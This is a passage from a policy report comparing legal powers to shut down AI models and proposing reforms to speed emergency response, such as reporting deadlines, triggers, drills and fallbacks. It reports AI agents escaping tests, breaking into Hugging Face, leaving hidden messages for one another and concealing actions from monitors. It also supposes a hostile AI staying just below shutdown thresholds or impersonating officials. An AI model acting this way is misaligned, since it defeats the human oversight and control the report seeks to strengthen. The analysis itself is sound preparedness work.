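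The power is meant for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story republished by Lost Coast Outpost. It would not have applied to OpenAI in July, because the company stopped the tests once it understood what was happening. Two other recommendations might have helped more. One would require large developers to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, and the other would cut the deadline for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours.

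It's less clear what would count as an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that the word is a matter of judgement and doesn't tell officials what evidence they need, but the article relied on summaries of the plan. In Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the full report and said it gives detailed guidance on emergency shutdown authority. Legislators will still have to turn that guidance into a legal test.

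California legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on the plan when he takes office in January. Many of the largest AI companies are headquartered in California, so a state order could apply to them directly. But Congress might take this power away. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have barred states from adding certain duties for AI developers. Trahan has since proposed keeping state laws that are more protective.

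### Anthropic's draft bill

By contrast, a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published on 16 October, would require a court order to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an order would last 45 days.

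No other federal agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to prepare its case.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out two further obstacles. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. He thinks the bill would probably make a court order harder to get than it is under existing law. Hashim adds that the bill would stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so California could not use its proposed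 power.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in this draft. It lost two models for more than two weeks under the June order, which the Commerce Department could not have issued by letter if the draft had been law. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). He also said that the draft left out some measures the company would like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

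One advantage of the draft over the Kill Switch Act is that officials could act before anything had happened. If investigators learned that someone was using a model to make a biological weapon, they could go to court at once, whereas under the Act Homeland Security would have to wait for deaths. But the Act would cover a model caught deceiving its monitors, which might not threaten 50 people soon enough to satisfy a judge under the draft. A good law would cover both situations.

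### The European Union, Britain and China

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model and, under Article 93, request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

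This power applies to the EU market, so a company could withdraw a model from the EU and still run it everywhere else, including on its own computers. The power would be of little use against an internal prototype like OpenAI's, which was never for sale. The Act also sets no emergency timetable. The Commission didn't ask OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the summer's break-ins until October, although it might move faster if an attack were still under way.

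Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let a minister give binding directions to important digital businesses, including large data centres, when national security required it. A proposed amendment would add a specific power to shut data centres down. This could help if the company running the AI refused to cooperate, because the order would go to the data centre's operator instead. But many of the models people use in Britain run on servers abroad, where a British order to a data centre wouldn't apply.

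China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, let regulators order a company to suspend a service. Regulators would normally tell the company to correct a violation first, but they can order a suspension immediately if the violation is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked. In a major security emergency, the central government can approve temporary limits on internet traffic in a particular region.

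Chinese companies have shown that they can switch off part of a service on a schedule. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that several of them had disabled photo recognition in their chatbots during the national university entrance exams to prevent cheating. But the companies had plenty of warning and knew when the exams would end. China's 2023 rules apply only to services offered to the public, so, like the American bill, they would not cover a model that a company was testing internally.

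| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | a covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | none in hours, company confirms "as soon as practicable" | petition within 48 hours, court within 60 days, order stays in force |
| California (recommendations) | an emergency in which the company won't act | state officials | immediate | for legislators to decide |
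| Anthropic's draft | imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | after the judge rules, lasting 45 days | judge hears the case before any order |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Commission finds a measure necessary and appropriate | European Commission | set case by case | EU courts, normally without suspending the measure |
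| UK bill, as introduced | threat to national security | government minister | set in the direction | judicial review |
| China's 2023 rules (in force) | violation that is serious or that the company won't correct | regulators | set by the regulator | official review or lawsuit, normally without suspending the order |

Officials can use any of these powers only if they know which company or building to send the order to, and they did not know this during the July break-in.

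### Should officials have to ask a judge first?

The main argument for letting officials order a shutdown without a judge's approval is speed, because a fast-growing harm would keep spreading while the judge decided. Judges can issue temporary orders on the same day, but someone has to explain the evidence to them first, and for a new kind of AI failure, explaining it could take longer than the decision.

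Supporters also argue that a clear power would be fairer than the June order. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic no reasons in its letter and stretched a law meant for exports. The Kill Switch Act would require the government to identify an incident, report to Congress and answer an appeal. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. The poll is good evidence that voters want companies to have an off switch, but weaker evidence that they want the government to control it.

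Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, compares shutdown powers to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster. He may be partly right, since a hospital would probably rather buy a model that its maker can control. But drivers control their own brakes, and an AI company might see this power as giving control to a government that recently tried to seriously harm it.

Abuse is the most serious objection to a shutdown power because of how the government has treated Anthropic. A federal judge found in August that officials had wanted to make an example of the company for criticising them. The law firm Jones Walker summarised her March ruling as letting the government choose its AI suppliers but not punish them for speaking up. Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* quotes a critic who calls executive authority over AI models "ripe for abuse no matter the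 administration". The critic was discussing a requirement for approval before release, but the objection applies at least as well to a power to switch off a product people already use.

The Kill Switch Act would give a hostile official wide discretion to order a shutdown. Models often do things their developers didn't intend, so almost any large AI company could have a model whose behavior might count as a loss-of-control scenario. The order would have to be proportionate, but the model could be offline for weeks before a court ruled on that. Broad definitions might also discourage companies from looking for problems and reporting them, since a company that reported its model hiding something from a monitor would be giving officials grounds to shut the model down.

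Narrowing the definitions would reduce the risk of abuse, but it would also exclude the small early signs, like the messages OpenAI's agents left in May, that give officials their best chance to prevent something worse. A time limit would be a better safeguard. Officials could act first, as the Supreme Court's 1908 ruling allowed Chicago to do with food it considered rotten, and the order would lapse after a few days unless a judge renewed it. This would barely hinder an honest response to a real emergency, and anyone who used the power to settle a grudge would soon have to justify the order to a judge. The Kill Switch Act has no such limit, and Anthropic's draft applies one only after a judge has agreed to the order.

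### Hospitals and utilities that depend on the model

Officials can also order a needless shutdown by honest mistake. Losing a chatbot for a weekend would mostly be an annoyance, and officials could reverse the order once they realized their error. But if hospitals were using the same model to check prescriptions, or an electricity company were using it to balance the grid, people could die in the hours before anyone restored it. The official who gave the order might not have known about these customers.

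The Kill Switch Act only partly deals with the harm a shutdown could do to people who depend on the model. When writing the rules for companies, CISA would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and ways to move customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model. But the bill doesn't require a backup, or require the Secretary to check who depends on a model before switching it off. The company would have to warn its users only "to the extent practicable", so in an emergency the warning might come after the model has stopped.

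Partial orders would do less damage than a full shutdown. In a case like the break-in, officials could stop the hacking tests without cutting off ordinary customers. If a jailbreak were the problem, they could have the company disable coding help for a few days while the model kept summarising medical notes. This works only if officials know which part of the system is dangerous, which might be impossible if the model hides its actions from its monitors. They would then have to choose between stopping everything and leaving the dangerous part running.

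Bureau of AI advises organisations to write down how they would disable each important AI system, how long that would take and what else would stop working, and then to practise the shutdown. Hospitals and utilities could do this without waiting for Congress. If they kept these plans up to date and gave them to the government in advance, an official deciding whether to shut down a model would at least know which hospitals to contact first.

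## Plans, staff and reforms that affect speed

A legal power to shut down an AI model is useful only if officials hear of the danger, know whom to call, and have people who can check the result. At the end of 2026, the United States had voluntary guidance for AI companies, a ten-year-old plan for cyber emergencies, and a cybersecurity agency that had lost almost a third of its staff. It was unclear which agency would lead the response if an AI agent escaped its developer's control.

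Fairly cheap preparation could save hours or days in a shutdown. Repairs are harder to speed up, because they depend mainly on how many skilled people a government can send.

### Ten voluntary practices for AI companies

In October 2026, three months after the Hugging Face break-in, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and breaking the limits its operator set. They don't count cases where a hacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, because they treat the trick as an instruction. They also define near misses and want companies to prepare for them. These definitions would probably cover the message board that OpenAI's agents built in May, but it is unclear whether California's reporting law does.

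Several practices address weaknesses that the July break-in exposed:

- Use fresh machines for each test where possible, and restrict how agents communicate, so that they can't leave notes for one another.
- Let agents reach only approved network addresses, through a gateway that somebody monitors.
- Build ways to stop agents quickly, and write down in advance which events should trigger them.
- Set up a channel through which outsiders can report an incident.

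An outside channel would have helped only a little in July, because Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it. Fresh machines might have helped more, since OpenAI's agents shared one server for weeks.

The agencies also warn companies not to rely solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). This advice will be hard to follow. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors because there is too much data for people to read.

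The agencies also want executives, once briefed on the risks, to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This makes sense for restarting, since OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July without understanding why the agents had broken out. But waiting for an executive before pausing a test could delay the response by hours. A company would do better to let anyone on shift pause a test and require an executive's approval to restart it.

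### National plans and exercises

The main American plan for a large cyber emergency is the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016. CISA published a draft update in December 2024 and took comments until February 2025, but Matthews still described it as a draft in November 2026. Under the draft, a coordination group would run the federal response to a major incident. The FBI would investigate and counter the threat, CISA would give victims technical help, and intelligence officials would gather information.

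These roles suit an attack by foreign hackers. If the attacker were an AI agent run by an American company, the government would mainly need that company to stop the agent. The Commerce Department, which ordered two Claude models offline in June, isn't one of the lead agencies Matthews lists.

The draft also grades incidents on a scale from white, for unconfirmed or insignificant events, to black, for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, stable government or American lives. On 16 July officials would have struggled to grade the Hugging Face break-in, because the known damage was small but nobody knew who had sent the agents or what else they were doing. A grade based on expected consequences may stay low until someone diagnoses the problem, which could be too late if the harm is growing quickly.

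In July 2025, the White House asked for AI to be included in the government's existing response plans, Raunak and Cihon told a workshop in May 2026. Fifteen months after that request, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, listed work still to be done. This included updating the agency's incident response guidelines and clarifying what a model's developer, the companies that deploy it and its users are each responsible for.

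China revised its national emergency plan in February 2025 and named AI safety risks alongside threats such as epidemics and cyberattacks. This gives Chinese officials a formal reason to prepare, but naming a risk doesn't show how quickly anyone could act on it.

Exercises have so far revealed little about speed. CISA's first AI exercise, in June 2024, was a four-hour discussion with private companies about a simulated cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*, participants looked for ways to share information, contact one another and cooperate. CISA held a second exercise that September and published a playbook for voluntary information sharing in January 2025. RAND's four "Robot Insurgency" games used a scenario closer to a rogue agent. Such discussions can show whether officials would agree on what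 to do, but they can't measure how long a company would take to find and stop every copy of a model.

### Staff at CISA and CAISSI

Nearly 1,000 people have left CISA since President Trump took office in January 2025, some of them fired, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). The agency planned to hire about 300. By September 2026, roughly 250 candidates were waiting for clearance, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) described the same hiring as nearly complete. Even if all 250 join, they will replace only about a quarter of the people who left.

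It is hard to know how much the workforce cuts have slowed CISA. In August, House Democrats asked GAO to find out which abilities the agency had lost (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts*). CISA wasn't especially quick before the cuts, as its late alert about the CrowdStrike outage showed. But an agency with fewer people can handle fewer emergencies at once, and emergencies can come close together, as they did in November 2026, when several large systems failed within a week.

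The government's specialists on frontier models work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April a new director lost the job within days. The next one, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported his resignation on 21 July, the day OpenAI told the public about its agents. The head of NIST has been filling in since Fall left.

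CAISSI has also stopped publishing its assessments of AI models, and its officials now informally report to the White House. In October, Reuters reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials there (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). The move could speed up a decision by putting people who understand the models closer to those who can order a shutdown. It could also reduce companies' and the public's trust in the evidence behind an order, and that trust was already weak in June. Leiserson called on legislators to "shore up our institutions" in testimony to Congress in December (*Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, 2026).

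### Which abilities a government would need

Governments usually prepare for the emergencies they think most likely or most harmful. Britain's experience shows the weakness of this. An influenza pandemic topped its list of risks from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not anticipate people spreading Covid-19 without symptoms. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose asking instead which abilities would be useful in many different emergencies. They tested the method in a pilot published in August:

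1. They chose four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI.
2. For each threat they picked three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to match every combination of answers. This gave them about 28 scenarios.
3. They listed 65 capabilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as containing a model that is already in use.
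4. For each capability in each scenario, they asked whether the government would need it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then scored its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

The second step is meant to limit bias. When the US government drew up 15 scenarios for national emergencies in the 2000s, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

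Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and up to 12 of those 13 were indispensable in loss-of-control scenarios. Governments also seemed worst prepared for these scenarios. The gap between what they would need and what they could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing agencies could handle more of the response.

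If a response needs 12 capabilities and each has an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is 0.9^12, or about 28%. For a 90% chance of overall success, each would need to work about 99% of the time. The true chance of success might be higher than the formula gives, because the same things, such as good leadership and enough staff, make several capabilities succeed or fail together. Even so, a government can't rely on a few excellent teams if nobody has prepared the other steps.

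However, the figure of 12 out of 13 is weak evidence. The researchers rated the capabilities themselves, and no capability had more than two ratings. When several scenarios fitted a combination, they chose the most severe. They also counted a capability as necessary if other necessary measures depended on it, which makes long chains more likely. The figure is also a maximum, and some loss-of-control scenarios needed fewer capabilities. But some of the 52 unrated capabilities might also be indispensable.

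Mengesha and colleagues treat their results as tentative. Their more useful finding may be that coordination ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried, whether the government wanted to avoid side effects or guard against the worst case. They recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which companies and foreign regulators would take part in a response. Both steps would be cheap, and governments could take them before agreeing on how likely any of the crises is.

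### Where reforms could save time

The table gives estimates of what eight reforms could achieve. They are rough and based on past emergencies, because no government has yet tested a full set of these reforms on an AI incident.

| Reform | Main stages | Help with a shutdown | Help with long repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting within 24 hours | detection | up to 2 days compared with a 72-hour limit | little |
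| Triggers and delegated authority | decision, legal authority | hours | little |
| Tested contact lines | diagnosis, execution | hours to days | some, by locating affected customers |
| Timed exercises | all, especially execution | hours to days | some |
| Liability protection | legal authority, execution | hours to days if a company hesitates | possibly months if suppliers won't start |
| Surge hiring and standing contracts | diagnosis, execution | some, if experts are ready | weeks to months |
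| Fallback systems | decision, execution | hours, because officials hesitate less | services continue during repairs |
| Expiry and review | verification | none directly | could cause delays |

### Reporting within 24 hours

A 24-hour reporting limit could let officials hear of an incident two days sooner than a 72-hour limit. If the harm doubled every six hours, it would be 1/256 as large at the earlier deadline. The difference may matter more as attackers adopt AI. CISA warned on 30 November that new AI hacking tools let attackers use familiar methods faster and against more targets (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). The next day, the FBI announced a plan whose aims include simplifying reporting.

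A company can't explain much about an incident within a day, so the first report should be short. The EU's cybersecurity law already requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. An AI company's warning might need to include only the model involved, what it has done, whether it is still running and a phone number that someone will answer.

An early report might not have prevented the July break-in, because OpenAI's staff dismissed the 27 June alert and officials could have done the same. A reporting duty would save time only if the government had people who could question the company's diagnosis.

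Too many reports could overwhelm an agency. Researchers at AI companies think agents may have escaped from tests hundreds or thousands of times in the summer of 2026, according to Johnson. A thousand escapes over three months would mean about 11 reports a day, and CAISSI has little money to investigate them. Companies could report serious incidents within a day and send the rest in a monthly summary, using the severity scores that NIST, NSA and CISA want them to adopt. Companies might also delay a report for legal review if they expected it to lead to a lawsuit or a shutdown order. Congress could reduce these delays by barring the use of an early warning as evidence of fault, while still allowing the use of the facts behind it.

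Congress should also put the deadline in the law itself. In 2022 it told CISA to write a rule requiring critical infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. CISA expected to finish the rule by September 2026 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026), but in November the rule was still waiting for White House review (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

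### Triggers and delegated authority

Officials can save hours by deciding in advance what evidence justifies an order and who may give it. On September 11, 2001, Benedict Sliney saved time by grounding civilian aircraft without first asking headquarters. This is only one success, and Sliney, who was on his first day in the job, could have made a terrible decision. But the government could easily have reversed his order, and ease of reversal is a good test for deciding which orders to delegate.

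Robert Saul, who runs a team at Amazon that helps cloud customers respond to incidents, gives companies similar advice. Saul (2026) recommends drawing a decision tree for each system, showing what staff can isolate without stopping essential work and the consequences of doing nothing. In his experience, teams that respond well stand out because they did the governance work before an incident, not because they are faster.

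A simple calculation can help set a trigger. Suppose a needless pause would cost *C*, waiting during a real incident would cost *W*, and the alarm has a probability *p* of being real. Pausing is the better choice when *p* × *W* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *W*).

The trigger for pausing an AI model should depend on how the model is used. As an invented example, suppose a break-in would cost $10 million. If pausing an internal hacking test costs $100,000, the company should pause when the alarm has even a 1% chance of being real. If hospitals use the model and pausing it would cost $10 million, the threshold rises to 50%. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts suits internal tests much better than hospital use.

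Fixed triggers have drawbacks. A hostile AI system with access to the threshold could stay just below it, and a rival company or foreign government might set off an alarm to get a model switched off. Officials can also waste time arguing whether an incident has crossed the threshold. A duty officer should therefore be able to issue an order lasting a few hours even if the threshold has not been reached, and a more senior official could then confirm or cancel it.

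### Tested contact lines

The government needs to be able to reach someone at each large AI developer and cloud company who can stop a system immediately, including at weekends. It also needs a contact like this at each data-centre operator, which could switch off a customer's machines if the developer couldn't. On 11 September 2001, officials lost most of an hour connecting the FAA to a conference call. With a direct line and an existing agreement on what to share, the security teams at OpenAI and Hugging Face might have compared evidence three days sooner.

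Reporting laws don't create a line for informal exchange between companies and officials. In NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of industry slides, information sharing is a continuous exchange in several directions, while reporting is a formal notice to a government body. Officials need both, because a company may be willing to ask about a strange log entry long before it is ready to declare an incident.

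CISA is setting up a new structure for coordinating with industry, according to Geller. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August proposal that would go further by designating AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency. This would give AI companies access to more federal help and an obvious agency to call. But CISA would need enough staff to answer, and the designation alone wouldn't give it the power to shut anything down.

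A contact list costs very little, but it goes out of date whenever people change jobs, as CAISSI's directors have done. Officials should test the numbers by calling them without warning about once a month. People on a call would also need a way to confirm each other's identity, because an AI agent could imitate an official's voice and order a company to shut down its defences. Calling back on a number agreed in advance would take a few minutes and prevent most such tricks.

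### Timed exercises

Before an emergency happens, a drill can show which step of the response would take longest. A drill in the spring, for instance, might have revealed that OpenAI had no company-wide tool for halting its tests. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills on detection, response, recovery and reporting, but companies can ignore the advice.

South Korea provides the best evidence that rehearsal helps. In December 2019 its disease specialists rehearsed a response to an unknown pneumonia that a family had brought home from China, and a month later they faced almost exactly that. They had also reformed their procedures after MERS, so the exercise doesn't fully explain how well they responded. The closing of American airspace in 2001 also suggests that regular practice matters more than a written plan.

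A useful AI exercise would involve a real shutdown. A company could switch off one model in one region at a quiet hour while a government observer times each of the six stages. Some exercises should include a false log, an executive who doesn't answer the phone and a hospital that needs an exception. Even a planned shutdown could disrupt customers, and a company might prepare so carefully for an announced test that the result would be misleading. Publishing only the total time and the slowest stage would let the public compare companies without giving attackers a detailed guide.

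### Liability protection

Companies may hesitate to help if they could be sued for it. The makers of swine flu vaccine hesitated in 1976 until Congress protected them. In 2005, Congress gave the health secretary a standing power to protect vaccine makers from most lawsuits during an emergency. The government used this power early in the Covid-19 pandemic, so Operation Warp Speed didn't have to wait for a new law.

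A law for AI incidents could protect data-centre operators, cloud companies and utilities from liability when they follow an official order in good faith. This would probably save hours or days in a shutdown, and more time in repairs, because contractors could start work without first negotiating who would pay for mistakes.

The protection should not cover the failure that caused the emergency. If AI developers expected an official order to cancel their own liability, they would have less reason to prevent incidents. Even with this protection, a business that the government cut off by mistake would still have lost money, so the law should let it claim compensation from the government, as people harmed by the swine flu vaccine could.

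### Surge hiring and standing contracts

A few well-informed people can carry out a shutdown, but repairs take many more. Suppose an AI agent damages computers at 500 hospitals and each needs 20 days of a specialist's time. The work would take 200 specialists 50 days, or 400 specialists 25 days if they never had to wait for one another. A government that began hiring only after the attack would get little help from its new staff, since federal hiring takes months. GAO took about 103 days on average to fill its most important posts in fiscal year 2024, according to DiMolfetta's August article. CISA's experience suggests that security clearances can delay recruits it has already chosen.

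Standing contracts avoid most of this wait. The government agrees prices and duties with several firms in advance, clears their staff, and calls them when it needs them. Pennsylvania benefited from a similar arrangement when it repaired Interstate 95. The EU now has a Cybersecurity Reserve of private firms that member states can call on after a large attack, with a budget of €36 million over three years. If no attack comes, governments can use the firms' prepaid time for prevention.

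Contracts signed in a rush during an emergency can fail. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, the US disaster agency hired a tiny company to supply 30 million meals to Puerto Rico. It had delivered only 50,000 when the agency cancelled the contract. Officials who arrange standing contracts before an emergency have time to check whether suppliers can do the work.

The same security firm might have contracts with the government, the hospitals and the AI company that caused the problem. In an emergency that affected all of them, it couldn't send the same specialist to each one. The government should count the specialists available as well as the contracts, and find out how many of those specialists other customers could also call. It will also have to manage conflicts of interest, because many of the people who best understand a frontier model work for its developer or hold shares in it. They can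 help diagnose the problem, but somebody independent should verify the repair.

### Fallback systems for essential services

A fallback lets a hospital or bank keep working, perhaps more slowly, after it loses an AI model. The fallback might be an older model, another company's product, or trained staff with paper forms. It would make the repair easier and also speed up a shutdown, because officials hesitate less when an order won't endanger patients. If a fallback cut the cost of pausing the hospital model from $10 million to $1 million, the threshold in the earlier formula would fall from 50% to about 9%.

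The Pentagon's seven-month effort to replace Claude shows that replacing an AI system can be slow. In Philadelphia, drivers could use a temporary road for months while crews rebuilt the bridge, which shows the advantage of restoring a basic service first.

Better monitoring can also limit how much an organisation has to shut down. A guide from Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that if an organisation can't tell how far an incident has spread, it may suspend far more systems than necessary. The institute therefore evaluates AI systems on how well staff can observe them and contain a problem. A hospital that knew which of its tasks used the model could switch only those to its fallback.

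Fallbacks cost money every year and are easy to neglect. Staff who always use the model may forget how to work without it, and a backup product may run on the same underlying model as the first. Hospitals should work without their main model for a few hours at least once a year, and check that the replacement doesn't come from the same developer. In her interview with Matthews, former White House official Theresa Payton similarly advises businesses to work out how they would make phone calls and operate with reduced service on their worst day.

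### Automatic expiry and review

An expiry date makes a fast shutdown power safer and therefore easier for legislators to accept, although it doesn't make the shutdown faster. The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, and they ended only because the Commerce Department chose to lift them.

How long an emergency power should last depends on its purpose. A shutdown order could expire after three to seven days unless a judge renewed it. Emergency powers for repairs should last much longer, because Pennsylvania's 21-day limit was far too short for rebuilding the bridge. A legislature could allow six months for hiring and contracting. The main risk is that a deadline arrives while the danger is still growing and the judge or legislature is still deciding. The law could let an order continue for a day or two in that case, but not indefinitely, because renewals can become automatic.

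Reviews save time mainly in the next emergency. South Korea's failures during MERS led to the procedure that let it approve a Covid-19 test quickly. In the United States, the Cyber Safety Review Board found out how agencies responded to the Log4j flaw, but the government dismissed the board's members in January 2025. Any new review body should have to publish the time of each response stage within about 90 days, including for false alarms. It would also need the power to demand records, because after the Hugging Face break-in OpenAI decided how much the outside investigators could see.
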